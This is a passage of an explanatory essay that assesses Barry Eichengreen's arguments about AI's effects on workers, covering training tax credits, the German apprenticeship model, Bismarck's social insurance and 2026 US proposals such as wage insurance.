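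#### Farming, credit and tutoring

Eichengreen's first example of a gain was Apollo Agriculture, a company that in 2023 was already using satellite images and machine learning to give small farmers in Kenya advice suited to their own land. He also thought that in places without bank branches or loan officers, AI could assess whether borrowers were likely to repay, so that people could lend to entrepreneurs through online platforms. In both cases AI would provide something people lack, and few existing workers would lose out.

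Eichengreen had the highest hopes for education, because he thinks development depends above all on people's skills and knowledge (human capital). Where teachers are scarce, an AI assistant could give each pupil individual instruction, and he added that "a bit of additional literacy and numeracy can go a long way". He cited no trial of such an assistant. A convincing trial would randomly assign pupils to lessons with or without the assistant and later test them all without it, because a pupil can produce good homework with a chatbot and learn nothing.

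Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo also favor using AI to individualize teaching, but Kishtainy reports that they expect this to require more teachers. If they are right, AI will help schools that can't find teachers less than Eichengreen hoped. Poor schools may also lack the electricity and internet connections that AI needs.

Even if tutoring succeeds, a child who learns to read better at eight won't earn more from it for perhaps ten years, whereas a call center can replace its staff much sooner. The gains would also go to different people, since better advice for a farmer in Kenya doesn't help an unemployed call-center agent in Manila.

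### Does AI produce more winners than losers?

Eichengreen concludes his 2023 column by saying that technological change has always created winners and losers, and that there is no reason why AI shouldn't produce "more of the former than the latter". His own example of handicrafts makes this less reassuring. China and India were home to about half the world's people in the early nineteenth century. If income per person stagnated or fell in both, it is hard to believe that winners outnumbered losers in the first decades of industrialization. His claim is much more plausible over two centuries, but that is far longer than a weaver's lifetime.

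Counting winners also leaves out how much each person gains or loses. Suppose that AI makes 900 workers better off by $1,000 a year each and 100 workers worse off by $6,000:

- total gain: 900 × $1,000 = $900,000
- total loss: 100 × $6,000 = $600,000

The winners could compensate the losers in full and still have $300,000 left, but they don't have to. If each winner gained only $500, winners would still outnumber losers by nine to one, but the workers as a group would be $150,000 worse off.

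A defender of Eichengreen could reply that he never said compensation was automatic. In 2021 he noted that faster productivity growth would bring governments more revenue, which could help to pay for it. His 2018 book is partly about what happens when compensation doesn't come. *The Historical Perspective on the Trump Puzzle*, a review, summarizes his view that populism rises when the winners of the previous period are "unwilling or unable to share their winnings" with the losers. His hopeful sentence of 2023 therefore depends on the winners being willing and able to share, a political condition that he described at length in 2018 but did not repeat.

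Inequality may also grow within countries. In 2021, Eichengreen worried that large firms were making most of the investment in digital technology while small firms fell behind, which would reduce competition. CFR adds that companies could use the money they save on staff to fund new businesses, which would create jobs, or to buy back shares, which mainly benefits shareholders.

Another objection is that AI performs cognitive work, so the past may be a poor guide. When machines took over spinning and weaving, the economy eventually created jobs for engineers, telephone operators and software designers. Technology creates new tasks at which people have an advantage over machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. If AI can learn the new tasks as quickly as people can, this effect may be much weaker. Some work would remain, but possibly at low pay, because an employer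 who can get an hour's worth of translation from AI for $2 won't pay a person much more for the same work.

Kishtainy answers that much of the economy is physical, and that AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe toddlers before it could take over completely. He cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that most of the conditions for such a takeover were far from met. But Nordhaus devised the tests before ChatGPT, and many people could lose without a complete takeover. If many office workers had to look for jobs in kitchens and nurseries, they might all find work, but wages there would probably fall.

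The recent "China shock" gives more hope for educated workers. In *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), an episode of the podcast The New Bazaar, Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group discussed the 5% of American workers, about six million people, whose industries faced the most competition from Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. The least skilled third had lasting earnings losses, and researchers could still find damage in some places two decades later. The most skilled also lost jobs, but they moved to other industries or cities and recovered. Raleigh and San Jose, which have many educated workers, were among the most exposed places but did well.

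Ozimek thinks that economists who failed to foresee the damage from Chinese imports may now be too pessimistic about AI. AI may affect people who are better at adapting than the shoe and furniture workers hurt by those imports, because the occupations most exposed to it employ many graduates. But a skilled worker who lost a manufacturing job in 2000 could move to an industry that Chinese competition had not reached. If AI reduces demand in law, software and finance at the same time, graduates will have fewer industries to move to.

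## What should governments and employers do for workers?

Eichengreen made his one specific proposal for workers at the end of his 2017 Social Europe column. Congress was then debating a tax reform that would let companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits. He suggested giving companies tax credits for their employees' lifelong learning instead. If people were to keep their occupations while the work changed, somebody had to pay for the retraining, and he wanted to give employers a reason to do so. He didn't say how large the credit should be, which courses would qualify or how much revenue the government would lose.

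### Machines, training and the tax code

A $100 deduction reduces a company's taxable profit by $100, which saves it $21 at the US corporate rate of 21%. A $100 credit reduces the tax itself by $100.

Firms can already deduct wages and most training costs in the year they pay them. Under ordinary depreciation they have to spread the cost of a machine over several years, and a tax saving is worth less the later it comes. Suppose a firm has $100,000 to spend, interest is 5%, and ordinary depreciation means five equal yearly deductions starting now:

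- training, deducted at once: $100,000 − $21,000 = $79,000
- machine, deducted over five years: $100,000 − $19,100 = $80,900
- machine, deducted at once: $100,000 − $21,000 = $79,000

An immediate write-off makes the machine $1,900 cheaper and leaves the cost of training unchanged, so a firm that only just preferred training may now buy the machine. But the write-off by itself only gives the two equal tax treatment, so Eichengreen's complaint is weaker than his wording suggests. His proposed credit would favor training. A 10% credit would cut the cost of the training to $69,000, provided the firm could still deduct the whole amount.

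Other taxes do favor machines. An employer owes payroll tax on wages but not on equipment, and it can deduct the interest on loans to buy equipment. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective tax rate was above 25% on labor and about 5% on equipment and software after the 2017 reform. A training credit would close little of that gap, since most of the cost of employing someone is pay.

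Congress passed the write-off that Eichengreen objected to. Companies could deduct the full cost of new equipment until the end of 2022, after which the share fell by 20 percentage points a year. A July 2025 law permanently restored the full write-off for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025 but added no general credit for training employees. Computers and servers qualify, so the rule helps companies that equip data centers. It matters less to offices that use AI, because a law firm that subscribes to a chatbot deducts the fee as an ordinary expense, as it would the cost of a training course. Repealing the write-off would affect that firm only if its AI supplier raised prices.

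### Why firms may train too little

Suppose a firm spends $10,000 on a course that raises an employee's output by $6,000 a year. If the skill is equally useful to a rival, the rival can offer her up to $6,000 a year more. The firm must match the offer or lose her, and either way it doesn't get its $10,000 back.

The economist Gary Becker concluded in *Human Capital* (1964) that workers would pay for such general training themselves, usually by accepting low wages while they learned. Apprentices do something like this, but a 45-year-old with a mortgage may not be able to live on low wages, and banks rarely lend against skills the borrower hasn't yet learned.

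In practice, firms do pay for some general training. Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained why in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), using German apprenticeships as their main case. An employer knows how good its trainees are and rivals don't, so rivals bid cautiously, and the employer can keep good workers while paying them less than they produce. The profit on those workers pays for the training. Firms should therefore train more where workers seldom change jobs, and workers in the United States change jobs often. A tax credit would cover part of an American firm's loss when a trained worker leaves, but rivals could still hire her away.

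### The German model

Eichengreen cited Germany as a country that had solved this problem. His account has four parts, some of which explain more than others.

Training starts with apprenticeships. An apprentice usually splits the week between a firm and a vocational school for two to three and a half years, and earns a training wage. Apprenticeships are the kind of training most relevant to AI's possible effect on beginners, because they bring young people into firms. If American employers have cut back on junior hiring because of AI, a credit for training employees won't help the people they didn't hire.

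Eichengreen also wrote that German companies keep investing in their workers because the workers "can insist on it", thanks to a seat in the boardroom under the codetermination law of 1951. That law is a poor explanation for Germany as a whole because it covers only larger coal, iron and steel companies, where workers' representatives have as many seats as shareholders'. Most board seats for workers come from other laws. A 1952 act, since replaced, gave workers a third of the seats in many other companies, and the current threshold is 500 employees. A 1976 act gave them half of the seats in companies with more than 2,000 employees, though the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, has a casting vote. All these seats are on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers but doesn't run the company. Workers are probably better able to insist on training through works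 councils, which employees elect at the workplace and which have legal rights over how an employer carries out its training.

Sector-wide schemes deal with poaching more directly. In German construction, employers and unions have agreed on a levy that all firms pay into a common fund, which refunds much of the cost of apprenticeships. A builder who poaches a trained bricklayer has therefore helped to pay for the training. An American tax credit would instead spread the cost over taxpayers, including those whose industries get nothing from it.

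The last part is a uniform federal curriculum for each recognized occupation, so an employer in Hamburg knows what a certificate from Munich means. These standards protect apprentices from firms that would use them as cheap labor. They also make apprentices easier for other firms to poach, which is one reason to combine standards with shared costs. A credit alone would bring neither to the United States. Eichengreen acknowledged that worker directors, strong unions and government regulation of training weren't part of the American system, and he seems to have offered the credit as something Congress could do without them.

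### Would the credit and the board seats work?

The main risk with any training subsidy is that it pays for courses firms would have provided anyway. England's Employer Training Pilots, which began in 2002, offered employers free or subsidized courses for low-skilled staff and compensation for the working hours they lost. In *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers*, Laura Abramovsky and colleagues (2011) compared employers in the pilot areas with employers in similar areas, before and after the scheme began, and found no statistically significant increase in training. Official evaluators had estimated that about 10 to 15% of the training in the scheme would not have happened without it. At that rate, the government pays for seven to ten courses for each extra one.

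A Dutch tax break is closer to what Eichengreen proposed. Employers could claim an extra deduction for training workers aged 40 or over. Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek (2004), in *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training*, found that workers just over 40 were 15 to 20% more likely to get training than workers just under 40. This was mainly because employers postponed courses until workers were old enough to qualify, not because the deduction led to more training.

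Michigan did better with grants to manufacturers. Harry Holzer and colleagues (1993), in *Are Training Subsidies for Firms Effective?*, compared firms that received a grant with other applicants and found that hours of training rose sharply, but only for the length of the grant. The firms also scrapped fewer faulty products, and that improvement lasted longer. These firms had to apply for money for a particular project, whereas a general credit would go to any company with a training budget. Congress could limit the waste by giving the credit only for spending above a firm's past average, although a company that was already training well would then get little.

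Studies of Germany and Norway suggest that giving workers seats on company boards doesn't raise wages. In August 1994, Germany stopped requiring new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees to give workers a third of supervisory board seats, but kept the rule for existing ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared companies founded shortly before and shortly after that date. Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages or on the share of income going to labor. Companies with worker directors invested at least as much in capital as the others, contrary to critics' predictions of harm. Christine Blandhol and colleagues (2020) found that Norwegian companies with worker directors paid more, but that their size and unionization explained the difference.

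Those studies cover pay and investment, while the support for Eichengreen's claim about training comes from research on works councils. Knut Gerlach and Uwe Jirjahn (2001) found more employer-funded training in German establishments with works councils. These establishments may differ from others in other ways, so this is much weaker evidence than the comparison around 1994.

### Bismarck and the case for social insurance

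In *The Populist Temptation*, Eichengreen made a broader case for protecting people from economic change, centered on social insurance, meaning public schemes such as unemployment benefits and pensions that pool the risk of losing income. His main example is Germany under Chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who introduced health insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and old-age and disability insurance in 1889. Eichengreen wrote that Bismarck acted out "not of love but of fear" of a working-class revolt, as quoted in a 2018 review by Boris Begović. He argued that this insurance, together with tariffs for farmers and manufacturers, suppressed anxiety about economic change on the left and the right.

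Kersting (2025), in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, tested the political effect of the health scheme, which paid sick workers at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks. About 35% of blue-collar workers already had health insurance through their trade or employer, and the reform extended it to all blue-collar workers outside farming. This let Kersting compare constituencies where many workers gained insurance with those where few did, over seven elections between 1874 and 1890, while allowing for the number of blue-collar workers in each constituency.

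The socialists, whom Bismarck wanted to weaken, gained votes because of the reform. In constituencies with one standard deviation more newly insured workers, their extra gain was about 80% of their average gain between the elections just before and after the reform. Kersting also finds suggestive evidence that the party became more moderate in response, turning toward parliamentary reform and away from revolution. Eichengreen may well be right if "anxiety" means revolutionary feeling, but if it means votes against the government, the health scheme increased it.

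Bismarck's insurance also didn't cover unemployment, the risk that matters most to someone who loses a job to a machine. Germany adopted unemployment insurance only in 1927, and Eichengreen regards its weakness as disastrous. During the Depression, the German government cut benefits to balance its budget, while in Britain benefit cuts lagged behind falling wages. In a 2019 interview with the Green European Journal, Eichengreen said the British dole helped limit the appeal of the fascist Oswald Mosley, as did the recovery after Britain left the gold standard in 1931.

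The book portrays the United States unfavorably. According to Yee, Eichengreen traces the country's weak social insurance to the lack of a strong state before the Depression, when Americans depended on "enlightened employers" for welfare. Workers lose employer-provided welfare when they lose their jobs. Eichengreen's tax credit has a similar drawback, which he didn't point out. It would let employers decide who gets trained, and it would end when the job does.

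Critics of the book doubt that welfare does as much to contain populism as Eichengreen thinks. Andrei Rogobete, in a review for the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics, objects to what he sees as a dogma that government is the solution. Yee finds the economic explanation of Britain and Germany in the 1930s lopsided because the book has so little on ideology and psychology. Britain also had much stronger political institutions than Germany. Eichengreen tells opponents of government action, in a passage that Diogo Senra Rodeiro quotes, that politicians who miss the connection between growth and populism lack either courage or logic. This hardly answers the critics' doubt, but he answers it better at the start of the book, where he attributes populism to a combination of economic insecurity, threats to national identity and an unresponsive political system. On that view, social insurance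 can help but isn't enough by itself.

Eichengreen's remedies in the book include faster growth, education, and tax incentives for firms to give employees a stake in the company. This would let workers share the profits if machines took over some of their work, but if the company failed, they could lose their savings along with their jobs. For workers whose jobs are gone for good, he recommended skills such as adaptability, dealing with people and speaking well. He noted that chefs, home health aides and security guards need these more than a degree. He expected the change to take decades. He also considered a universal income and taxes on robots. All of this dates from 2018, and he has not said since whether generative AI strengthens the case for social insurance. One can reasonably infer that he would think so, since his argument is about lost income, whatever the cause.

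### The plans of 2026

The 2026 plan closest to Eichengreen's proposal is RAISE US, a nonprofit launched in June. Its founders are Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that it has more than $500 million for education and training and is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Like Eichengreen, the founders want to work through employers, and they are exploring corporate tax changes that would keep people in work. Their partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which sell the technology that may displace the workers. Unlike Eichengreen's proposed credit, which is for training people to stay in their existing careers, the nonprofit aims to help people move to new ones.

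A claims adjuster with 25 years' experience may retrain successfully and still start near the bottom of another occupation, with a much lower income. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a center-left Washington think tank, therefore adds federal wage insurance, which temporarily pays people part of the difference when they have to take a worse-paid job. An earlier US scheme for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference for two years, up to about $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $46,000 to $38,000 would have received $4,000 a year.

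The evidence is better for wage insurance than for training credits. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied that scheme in "Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers", which Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) discusses. They compared workers just old enough to qualify with workers slightly too young. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned over $18,000 more in the next four years, a gain of 26%. Higher tax receipts and lower unemployment benefits covered the cost. The workers were near 50 and their jobs had gone abroad, so the results may not apply to younger workers or to jobs lost to AI.

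Retraining for the same group has a more mixed record. Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program that offered displaced workers retraining and longer unemployment benefits. It estimated the program's effects using differences in how often government investigators approved applications. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the program failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. Applicants had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Proving that AI caused a job loss would be harder, since a firm may dismiss people because of AI, weak sales or both. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*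 avoids this problem by proposing better support for people who lose a job for any reason.

Stronger unemployment insurance is the most common proposal and the closest to Eichengreen's book. US benefits vary greatly by state, and Third Way wants a national minimum, wider eligibility and payments that automatically last longer when layoffs rise. But higher benefits won't help people who never claim them. In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Equitable Growth says confusing rules and a complicated application process keep eligible workers from claiming benefits.

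Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions run both unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with unions. This would create one of the institutions that Eichengreen said the United States lacked. It would give unions a larger role than the German schemes he described, which employers and unions run together. But union membership is at a historic low, so unions would first have to build much of the organization needed to run these programs.

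All these plans have to deal with health insurance, which Edwards (2026) considers the main obstacle to helping the long-term unemployed in the United States. Workers who were insured through an employer must either buy their own coverage or keep the old plan and pay the employer's share as well as theirs, just when their pay has stopped. That makes a year-long course hard to finish even if tuition is free. Edwards also suggests letting people take a public job instead of unemployment benefits. This might suit young people who can't find a first job, since they have no previous wage for wage insurance to top up and usually can't get unemployment insurance without a record of earnings.
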